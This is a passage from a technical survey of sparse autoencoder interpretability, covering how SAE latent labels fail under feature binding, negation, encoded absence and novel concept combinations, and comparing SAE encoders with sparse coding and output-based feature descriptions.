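Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE versions of three SAE designs on four fairly small language models. They then tested single latents on six classification tasks, such as identifying the profession in a biography or the language of a text. For each task, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on that latent alone. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the tasks and the three designs:

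| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The average gain is about 8 points, with similar reconstruction error. The gain is smallest in the largest model, where the sentiment recognition score fell in two of the three designs. Latents that track a class more closely should be easier to label. But none of these tasks involves compounds, so the gain is at best indirect evidence about composition. A decoder with the same shared matrix but no interaction terms would be a useful control, since the main ablation compares only versions with these terms.

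The argument for composition depends more on a comparison with word statistics. Across pairs of latents in GPT-2, Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between the strength of the learned interaction and how often the two latents fired on the same token. In an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the covariance of two latents' activations and how often they fired together was 0.82.

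I would expect most of that contrast whatever PolySAE had learned.

Covariance is computed from the same record of which latents fire together, so it is almost certain to track co-occurrence. The interaction strengths are computed from the decoder's weights alone. Random weights would also give a correlation with co-occurrence near zero, so the result shows that the interactions don't merely copy co-occurrence, but not what they represent instead.

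In a more direct check, GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of the stronger interactions by how well each matched the compound that its two latents suggest. About 12% scored above 0.9. Good examples include "surgery" with "trans" in a text about gender reassignment surgery, and "genetic" with "mod" in one about genetically modified trees. Without scores for random pairs of latents that often fire together, it's hard to say whether 12% is high.

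In the last test, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two PolySAE latents to GPT-2's activations and checked how highly the model ranked a target word. When the latents were "Canada" and "oil", a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline led to "Keystone XL", while the matching latents of an ordinary SAE led to "Trans Mountain". The target ranked higher than without steering in 230 of 324 cases and lower in three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 compounds. However, they added only $d_i + d_j$, without the interaction term. The test therefore suggests that PolySAE learns good directions for single latents, and that GPT-2's later layers can produce the compound from their sum.

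### Which colour goes with which shape

Even a complete and accurate list of active features can leave out part of the meaning. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" both mention red, blue, a square and a circle, but they pair the colors and shapes differently. Keeping track of which features belong to the same object is called binding.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define it with two lists. The feature code $F$ records which features are present in a scene, and the object code $O$ records which combinations are. The binding information in a representation $Z$, beyond what the features explain, is:

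$$I(O; Z \mid F) = H(O \mid F) - H(O \mid Z, F)$$

$H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose that every picture shows one of the two scenes above, each half of the time. The feature code is the same for both scenes, so one bit of uncertainty remains about the objects. Four latents that each fire when their feature is present also give the same output for both scenes, so nobody could use their labels to tell the scenes apart, even though all four labels are correct.

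The same study tested vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image and another that summarises the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, and a probe could read most of that only by multiplying the vector's entries together. The patch vectors together held nearly all of the information.

Something similar may be true of text. The latents active at the word "square" can include "red", and those active at "circle" can include "blue", so a reader can tell which color goes with which shape from where each latent fires. Averaging activations over a sentence, or looking only at its last token, could lose this information.

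Reusing the same features for different objects can also cause errors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined models that process both images and text, and found that objects sharing one feature had moderately similar representations. This pattern fitted a code made of reusable parts (a correlation of 0.93) better than one with a separate representation for every combination (0.63). The study attributes binding errors to interference between the shared parts. Separate representations would avoid that interference, but then there would be no general "red" feature to label.

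A representation can also be a sum of objects instead of a sum of concepts. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found this in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Probes could recover the objects from image embeddings and from text embeddings, although CLIP behaved like a bag of concepts when matching images with text. An SAE trained on such embeddings might well learn a latent for "red square" and none for "red".

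### Ways to store a relation

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways that a network could represent relations between features. In its example, a duck is perched on a capybara. If the network just adds the duck and capybara vectors, it gets the same sum when the capybara is on top. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors for the upper and lower animal, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the vectors at their two tokens. The last column is partly inferred from the survey.

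| Scheme | What the network stores | What happens to the label "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | $Ax + By$ | two latents deserve it, one for each position |
| Pointer | $t_1 + A p_2$, where $p_2$ is the position of the other word | it holds, but other latents carry the relation as a position |
| Shared identifier | vectors with $A_{\text{id}} t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}} t_2$ | it holds, but the relation may have no latent |
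| Outer product | a compressed form of $x y^{\top}$ | it may split into "duck on capybara", "duck on log" and so on |
| Binary code | $x \oplus P(y)$, where $P$ shuffles the entries | it may fit no latent, because each entry depends on both animals |

Matrix binding is the closest to what attention layers do. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word, so that the vector for "shovel" in "yellow shovel" becomes $v_{\text{shovel}} + A v_{\text{yellow}}$. If $A$ is a random rotation, $A v_{\text{yellow}}$ is nearly at right angles to $v_{\text{yellow}}$, so a latent that detects "yellow" at the word itself won't fire at "shovel", but a second latent will. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A researcher might label both latents "yellow" and find that each misses half of the cases. The union test would also fail, even though the model had preserved both concepts.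 Echo features can't explain why a noun's own latents stop firing, because matrix binding leaves the noun's term unchanged.

An identifier only has to give two words matching vectors within one text. The vectors could be effectively random from one text to the next, so an SAE would have no stable direction to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that standard methods miss in this way "dark matter".

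With outer products, a thousand concepts give a million possible features, one for each ordered pair, and an SAE will learn only those that occur often enough. The survey mentions an earlier catalogue of SAE latents that had one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. A combination like "inspiring architecture" might be too rare to get its own latent. Labels would then transfer only to common phrases.

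Wattenberg and Viégas call these consequences conjectures. They cite evidence that language models use something like pointers and identifiers, but the evidence for outer products is mixed.

### Latents that make sense only together

A label can also mislead because the latent works as part of a group. In a 2024 project for the research programme PIBBSS, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often two latents fired on the same token, divided this by how often at least one of them fired, and kept only the strongest links.

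One group in GPT-2 had eight latents for days of the week. Seven of them each fired on a different day. The eighth fired alongside any of the seven when the day's token had no space in front of it. "Tuesday" is a reasonable label for the eighth latent's strongest examples, but a poor guide to what it does on "Friday". Similar groups had a shared latent that distinguished "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, or "German" from "Germans".

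In another group, on Gemma, the labels worked well together. One latent fired on the word "of" in every phrase about a quantity, and others fired on "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent on "many of", but weaker on "almost all of". No single label mentions "many", but a reader could work it out from the relative strengths. An on/off test would not distinguish the two phrases, because both latents are active on both.

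Clarke and colleagues found these cases by browsing, so the cases don't show how common such groups are. Most of the latents they examined still made sense individually, and the groups became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs.

### Negation

A "cat" latent should fire on "not a cat" under the mention reading, but not under the application reading. No published experiment appears to have recorded how SAE latents labelled with ordinary concepts respond with and without negation. Several studies from 2026 instead trace how models process the negation itself, which gives some idea of what such an experiment would find.

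Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for latents that represent negation. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and asked models to translate them. In Gemma 3 4B, one latent fired strongly on negation words in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Adding its direction to a positive sentence produced a negative translation, and subtracting it from a negative sentence produced a positive one. In each language, at least 91% of attempts flipped the negation and kept the rest of the content the same.

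If one direction can negate a sentence without disturbing its content, the model may represent "not finish" roughly as "finish" plus a negation component. The latents for the content would then stay active, as the mention reading implies. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't record those latents, and translation may be a special case because the model needs the content to translate it.

A separate negation latent also raises the binding problem again. In "The shovel is old but not broken", it shows that something is negated but not what. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the selected latent fired on the words inside the negated part of the sentence, which would help show what is negated.

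Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced negation through Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the hypothesis that the model suppresses words related to "amphibian" with the hypothesis that it constructs a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes alternatives such as "mammal".

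They found evidence of both. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the negated word, and by layer 4 of Llama a simple classifier could detect it there almost perfectly. Around layer 14, attention passes the result to the end of the prompt. In over 80% of examples, its output promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, it suppressed words related to the original concept. Both percentages are generous, because an example counted if even one related word was among the top ten in any of nine layers.

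Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give suppression a larger role. They asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Where the models had correctly answered the question without "not", they repeated that answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When a model did change its answer, some attention heads retrieved less information about "Madrid", and other components promoted a default alternative such as "Paris". The two studies may differ partly because of their prompts, since a question about Spain's capital has one specific answer to suppress.

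In the second study, negation changed how much the end of the prompt drew on the word "Spain" more than it changed the information stored at that word. Together with the other results, this suggests that when a concept is negated, its latent will usually stay active at the concept's own word and may weaken later in the sentence. A test of "not a cat" should therefore measure the "cat" latent in both places.

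A test of negation should also look at the pre-activation, because an ordinary latent's activation can't go below zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that a latent restricted to positive values can't represent both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment, so an SAE needs two latents or loses one end. For the same reason, when a "cat" latent is at zero, its activation doesn't show whether the text denies that something is a cat or never mentions cats.

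### Fake legs and fake guns

There is even less evidence on privative adjectives such as "fake". According to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), most earlier computational work on combining adjectives with nouns doesn't discuss them. No study described so far tests whether a "gun" latent fires on "fake gun".

Some evidence comes from models' answers. For *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote short contexts for phrases such as "fake leg" and rated whether the noun still applied. One context described a nineteenth-century fake leg made of wood and leather, and the model answered "Probably not".

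Such contexts could be a good test for latents. The phrase "fake leg" stays the same while the story before it changes, so its wording can't explain a difference in activation. If a "leg" latent follows the application reading, it should activate more strongly in stories where the model treats the fake leg as a leg. If it activates equally strongly in all of them, it probably tracks the word.

### Features that respond to what is missing

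A feature can also depend on a concept that its label never mentions, because the feature fires only when that concept is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence and define it by its effect: adding the concept to the input lowers the activation. The simplest version has a positive connection from one concept, with strength $p$, and a negative connection from another, with strength $q$:

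$$z = \max(0,\ p - q)$$

In an image classifier, $p$ might stand for the features of an Irish setter and $q$ for the snout of a different breed. The strongest examples all have a high $p$ and a $q$ near zero, so they show only setters. The label will be "setter", which will fail on a picture of a setter next to the other dog.

To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer of an image model and pasted a small patch into a corner. These are the average activations for two of the models:

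| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| one that strongly activates the unit | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| one that gives the unit its lowest activation | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The last kind of patch removed most of the activation even though the rest of the image was still there. Random patches had little effect, so the damage to the image can't explain the drop.

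The experiment also bears on Mu and Andreas's formulas, such as "water but not blue". Patches showing the concept after "not" lowered activations no more than random patches did. So the "not" in such a formula generally describes where the neuron was inactive in the dataset, which doesn't mean that the concept suppresses the neuron.

Hesse and colleagues studied only image models and left language models to future work. But the same mechanism appears in the algebra of absorption, where the encoder row of the "starts with S" latent is $s - \delta w$. This subtracts the direction for the word "short", so by Hesse and colleagues' definition, the latent encodes the absence of "short".

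They look for such cases among the inputs with the lowest activations, measured before the ReLU sets them all to zero. For a "shovel" latent, a researcher could collect texts that mention shovels and sort them by pre-activation, lowest first. Modifiers that recur in the lowest texts are good candidates for what the label leaves out, and adding them to new sentences would show whether they suppress the latent.

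## Familiar concepts in new combinations

Even when a phrase means exactly the sum of its parts, an SAE's training data may never have combined those parts. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) calls this a compositional shift, in which every attribute occurs in training but some combinations appear only in the test data. The paper studies classifiers, but the definition applies equally well to SAEs and probes. Such shifts are common because a million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, and no training text contains them all.

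### Whether the network or the tool fails

Suppose a "shovel" latent does not activate on a combination that was absent from its SAE's training data. The network may have built its activation from other components, without a shovel direction, or the direction may be present and the SAE may have failed to detect it. A better SAE would help only in the second case.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's activation for a combination is the sum of its activations for the parts. They gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, then compared the sum of the first two activations with the third. They did the same with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the joint activation significantly better than the two separate activations matched each other.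 The pixels showed no such effect, so it doesn't simply come from the pictures. The result suggests that a network can combine familiar things in an orderly way, though ten examples are few, and two objects side by side are an easier case than an adjective and its noun.

An SAE can also lose information that the activations contain. Zhang and colleagues report that a linear classifier on the original activations reached an F1 of about 0.998 on Imagenette, a small set of labelled photographs. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The comparison favours the classifier, which had more supervision, but the gap is large.

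### A straight boundary that bends

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain how a tool can fail on new combinations even when the network itself works correctly. Their smallest example has three concepts in a plane, the arrangement that produced interference earlier. At most two concepts are present at once, each with a strength $z_i$ between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3.

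In a space with one axis per concept, the boundary $z_1 = 0.5$ is a flat surface. Squeezing three axes into a plane turns it into two line segments that meet at an angle. The segment parallel to direction 2 is correct for inputs with concepts 1 and 2, and the segment parallel to direction 3 is correct for inputs with concepts 1 and 3. A linear probe's boundary is a single straight line, and the training data push it towards the segment for concepts 1 and 2.

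Let the directions lie 120 degrees apart, with direction 1 of length 2 and the others of length 1. A probe that reads $z_1$ correctly on the training data must ignore direction 2. The geometry then forces it to subtract half of concept 3:

$$r = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3$$

| Concepts present | Reading $r$ | Errors at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | $z_1$ | none |
| 2 and 3 (training) | $-\tfrac{1}{2} z_3$ | none |
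| 1 and 3 (new) | $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3$ | misses half of the cases with $z_1 > 0.5$ |

With $z_1 = 0.7$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, for example, the reading is 0.3 and the probe does not detect concept 1. If the strengths are evenly spread, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. All the errors are misses, which are worse than false alarms if concept 1 is something a monitor should catch. Adding the missing pair to the training data would not solve the problem, because no single line can fit both segments.

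### Solving for the mixture each time

Sparse coding takes a different approach. For every new activation $y$, it searches for a small set of dictionary directions that add up to it. If the columns of $W$ are the directions and $h$ holds their strengths, the task is:

$$\min_{h \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. This version rules out negative strengths, as most SAEs do. A standard way to solve it has four steps:

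1. Start with every strength at zero.
2. Subtract the current mixture from the activation.
3. Read what is left along each direction, adjust the strengths accordingly, and replace negative strengths with zero.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the strengths settle.

In the triangle example, with all three directions of length 1 and concepts 1 and 2 present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. An SAE encoder would have to set the strengths from these readings alone. The solver instead adjusts the strengths over many rounds. With a step size of two thirds and a negligible penalty, it first gives concepts 1 and 2 a strength of 0.33 each and subtracts that mixture. Both strengths rise to 0.56 in the next round and 0.70 in the one after, and eventually approach 1, while concept 3 stays at zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA, a faster version of this procedure that typically takes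 100 to 300 rounds.

The answer is right because every exact solution has the form $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$. Strengths can't be negative, so $t$ is at least zero, and the sparsest solution has $t = 0$. When all three concepts are present at strength 1, however, the activation is zero, and the sparsest explanation is that none of them is present. With strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the method returns 0.7, 0.5 and 0, because both mixtures produce the same activation. No method could distinguish the two mixtures using the activation alone.

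### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a solver like this must succeed. If at most $k$ concepts are present, the solver can recover them only if no two different mixtures of $k$ or fewer concepts give the same activation. Two such mixtures differ in at most $2k$ strengths, so it is enough for every set of $2k$ or fewer directions to be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

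The triangle meets this condition only for $k = 1$, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. Ruling out negative strengths helps. The exact condition is then about the ways in which directions can cancel:

$$\sum_i v_i d_i = 0, \quad v \ne 0$$

Every such cancellation must have more than $k$ positive weights or more than $k$ negative ones. In the triangle, the three weights in a cancellation are always equal, so they all have the same sign. Two concepts can therefore be recovered, but not three.

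Nobody can check every set of directions in a large dictionary. Compressed sensing instead relies on the restricted isometry property, which says that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every mixture of up to $2k$ concepts:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert h \rVert^2 \le \lVert Wh \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert h \rVert^2$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, no two different mixtures of $k$ concepts can produce the same activation. If it is small enough, minimising the total strength also finds the sparsest mixture. Random directions very probably have a $\delta$ this small once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \ln(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of concepts. A trained network's directions aren't random, and the guarantee also requires the directions to be known.

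### Why a fixed encoder is at a disadvantage

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. A concept is linearly represented if it adds a fixed direction to the activation. It is linearly accessible if a single dot product with the activation can recover its strength.

Access needs many more dimensions. A reader for one concept picks up some interference from each of the others, and in the worst case all of it pushes the same way. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$, each overlap has to be below about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better:

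$$d \ \gtrsim\ \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 present at once, requires about 920 dimensions for a solver and 20,000 for linear readers. A typical activation with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. These figures leave out constant factors, but the constant for the solver was about 2 in their synthetic tests. At that value, the solver would need about 1,840 dimensions, still well under 4,096.

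An SAE latent is a linear reader with a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that these additions don't significantly increase the number of concepts a layer can hold.

The triangle shows why an encoder can fail. Latent 1 should read 1 when concept 1 is present, whether alone or with concept 2. Because readings add up, latent 1 must read 0 along direction 2, and by the same argument along direction 3. But a reading that is zero along two different directions in a plane is zero everywhere in that plane, so latent 1 can't read 1 on concept 1.

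O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this whenever there are fewer dimensions than concepts. The amortisation gap is the difference between the strengths an encoder computes and the best available ones. "Amortisation" refers to spreading the computation of inference over all inputs by training one encoder instead of solving each case separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

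The proof covers the worst case, because it requires exact strengths on every allowed mixture. An encoder can do much better on mixtures that are common in its training data, but it hasn't been tuned for new combinations.

The proof does not cover more powerful encoders, but they may still have the same problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in a three-concept example. The larger encoder recovered the concepts' strengths almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but it was completely wrong on the new pair, assigning every point to a pair from training. It had apparently learned which concepts go together as well as how to detect them.

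### Tests with held-out combinations

These results are compatible with the toy union test, which the SAEs of Bolik and colleagues nearly passed, because the training data differed. In the toy test, each concept switched on independently, so training included chance combinations of all kinds. Barin-Pacela and colleagues deliberately removed some combinations from training. Concept 1 appeared only with partners from one half of the list of concepts during training, and only with partners from the other half in the test. The activations were exact sums of random directions, so the network could not have caused any failure.

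They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true concept with its best-matching latent and averages the correlations. A score of 1 is perfect. They also trained a simple classifier on each method's output to decide whether concept 1 was above 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was right on about 97% of new combinations at every size, from 50 concepts to 10,000, so the activations always contained the necessary information. When FISTA had to learn the dictionary, it alternated between solving for the strengths and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, this version reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE outputs were no more useful than the raw activations.

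The SAEs still performed poorly with more training data. With 100 concepts, 10 of them present at once, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the MCC of sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1.

### Dictionary or encoder

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, recovery should have jumped:

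| Dictionary | How the strengths are found | Typical MCC |
|---|---|---|
| the SAE's | the SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| the SAE's | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| learned by sparse coding | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |

The swap made little difference, so they attribute the failure to the dictionary. The SAEs' dictionary vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. Their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.33 (an angle of about 70 degrees) to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. Even a careful solver will find the wrong concepts if it works with the wrong directions. A label would also be unreliable, since it would describe a direction that matches no single concept.

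The conclusion is less convincing for TopK SAEs on small problems. With 100 concepts, the SAEs' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, yet only about half of the latents that the encoder switched on were correct. Sparse coding that started from the same dictionary already had an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations, so the encoder seems to have been the problem. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar when they supplied the true dictionary. An ordinary SAE encoder did nearly 10% worse than one with a hidden layer, and solving for each input separately did best. A good dictionary is necessary, but a one-pass encoder can still lose part of its benefit.

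At 5,000 concepts, none of the methods learned a good dictionary. With ten concepts present at a time, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents, of which about one was correct. TopK SAEs activated the right number, but about 97% were wrong. Sparse coding also failed, with an average cosine of about 0.25, and its results were similarly poor on familiar and new combinations.

The uniqueness proof by Peng and colleagues offers limited help here, because a compositional shift breaks its assumption that the inputs cover every combination.

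### Results on real language models

On a real model the true dictionary is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well each method's output supports text classification. They used eight datasets, including biographies, product reviews and news, and trained a classifier on each method's output. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
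| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. Its lead over the SAE averaged 1.2 points, but its lead over raw activations was only about 0.2 points on both Gemma and Pythia. The Pythia comparison used 50,000 tokens of training text, far fewer than researchers normally use for an SAE.

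None of these datasets reserves combinations of familiar concepts for testing. The results therefore show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but they don't show that it handles new combinations better in a language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark tests this for natural text.

Sparse coding, which solves for the feature activations on each input, doesn't automatically make features easier to label, either. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 features from each of three methods on GPT-2 and then predict where those features fire. The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, but 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer. They suspect they hadn't trained the sparse coding version well enough.

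The encoder swap would take little compute to test a single label. If a "shovel" latent doesn't activate on "yellow shovel", a researcher can keep the SAE's dictionary and solve for the latents' strengths directly. If the shovel direction then becomes active, the encoder probably missed it. If it stays at zero, the dictionary may be wrong, another latent may have absorbed the direction, or the model may not represent the shovel there in the usual way.

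### One concept across several datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a broader kind of shift, in which the whole setting of a concept changes. Their concept was answerability, or whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 for the single latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They then tried the same latents on four other datasets:

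- IDK has questions about short passages, much like SQuAD.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions about passages.
- The equations dataset asks for a result such as $n/v$, sometimes with a variable whose value is missing.
- The celebrity dataset asks for the age of a famous actor or of someone with a made-up name.

On SQuAD itself, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets were mixed. Several latents did well on equations, a few matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Combining up to five latents helped on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

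Rewording the instructions in five ways made little difference, so the latents didn't depend on one particular wording. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy in every case, but these were not the latents from the SQuAD search. Labelling a SQuAD latent "unanswerable question" would therefore be reasonable for SQuAD but misleading for other datasets.

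Heindrich and colleagues suggest that the SAE's training objective and feature splitting cause the problem. Another possibility is that the model has no single concept of answerability. It may use three different computations to detect that a passage leaves out a date, that an equation lacks a value and that a name is unfamiliar. If so, the SAE's use of different latents would accurately reflect the model, and one label should not be expected to cover them. The uneven results of the linear probes are compatible with either explanation.

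### What supervision adds and assumes

If an SAE learns the wrong directions on its own, researchers can specify which concepts it should learn. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes", "on horseback" and "holding a gun". Each concept has its own block of ten numbers, which are all zero for prompts that lack the concept and take the same learned values for every prompt that contains it.

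Training fits these values $Y$ and a decoder $W$ to the model's internal representations $X$ of the prompts:

$$\min_{W,\,Y}\ \lVert X - W\sigma(Y) \rVert$$

There is no sparsity penalty because the list of concepts already fixes which entries are zero. This removes the incentive for absorption, since a "blond hair" block can't switch off when a more specific concept appears.

El Harzli and colleagues left some combinations out of the training prompts. For example, characters with blue eyes never had blond hair in certain scenes. They then took such a scene with a brown-haired character, set the brown-hair block to zero, filled in the blond-hair block and generated an image. They checked more than 50 of these images by eye and judged that the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. With no failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. They add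 that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

The method requires researchers to list the concepts in advance, so it can't discover one that nobody thought of. They also have to know which concepts each training prompt contains, which is easy when they write the prompts themselves but much harder for ordinary text. And because each concept has the same values everywhere, the method assumes that concepts combine by addition, which suits "blond hair" better than "fake gun".

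This version also has no encoder, so it can write a new combination into the model but can't read one out. El Harzli and colleagues describe an optional encoder but didn't train it, and even that encoder needs a list of the concepts in each input. Their experiment is evidence that a decoder can learn directions that recombine. A "shovel" label also needs an encoder that detects the shovel in a phrase nobody has annotated.

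## Whether labels predict what features do together

People use a feature's label to describe both which inputs activate the feature and what the feature does to the model's output. For example, they expect a "shovel" latent to detect shovels, and they expect the model to write about shovels when they turn the latent up. Most of the experiments so far tested only the claim about inputs.

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes words about war more likely in the output. Phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war" connect the two topics, but a reader who knew only one of them couldn't guess the other.

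A researcher who had seen only the activating examples might label this feature "competitive bidding" and test it on "fierce bidding" and "no bidding". If the feature mainly promotes "war" as the next word, a better test would compare contexts where that word is likely with contexts where it isn't.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence for a label. In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a short description.

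- MaxAct, the usual method, collects the text that activates the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj looks at which tokens the feature's direction $d$ points towards. It computes $W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$, where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The evidence is the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
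- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets, with and without the feature fixed at a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out everything later layers do to the feature. TokenChange includes those effects, but only on random text.

They then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified or suppressed the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model was given these continuations and two sets made with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

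The table shows the percentage of passing labels for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs read a layer's full activation, while others read the output of its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

| Evidence for the label | Full activation: input test | Full activation: output test | MLP: input test | MLP: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
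| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| All three kinds of evidence, one label | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

Labels based on activating examples did better on the input test, while labels based on a feature's effects did better on the output test. For MLP latents, the usual kind of label was hardly better than guessing at identifying what the latent does. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved results on both tests, which makes sense if each kind captures a different aspect of the feature.

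The input scores are also low for such an easy test. Over 40% of the MaxAct labels failed, even though the comparison sentences were unrelated to the label and one strongly activating sentence out of five could be enough to pass. The test didn't include modified phrases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read and compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 latents, using only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as bidding and war. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 there was no clear relation. Disagreement may be more common among latents in general, since these labels had passed both tests.

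Output labels can describe only what the vocabulary can express, so they are unsuitable for a latent that tracks position in a sentence. They are also a weak guide to which inputs activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output labels to write prompts for 1,850 latents with no known activating text, and 576 of these latents fired on at least one prompt. Only 12% of the 576 fired on a sentence written from the label, while 73% fired on a single token placed after the beginning-of-text marker.

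### Which latents affect the output

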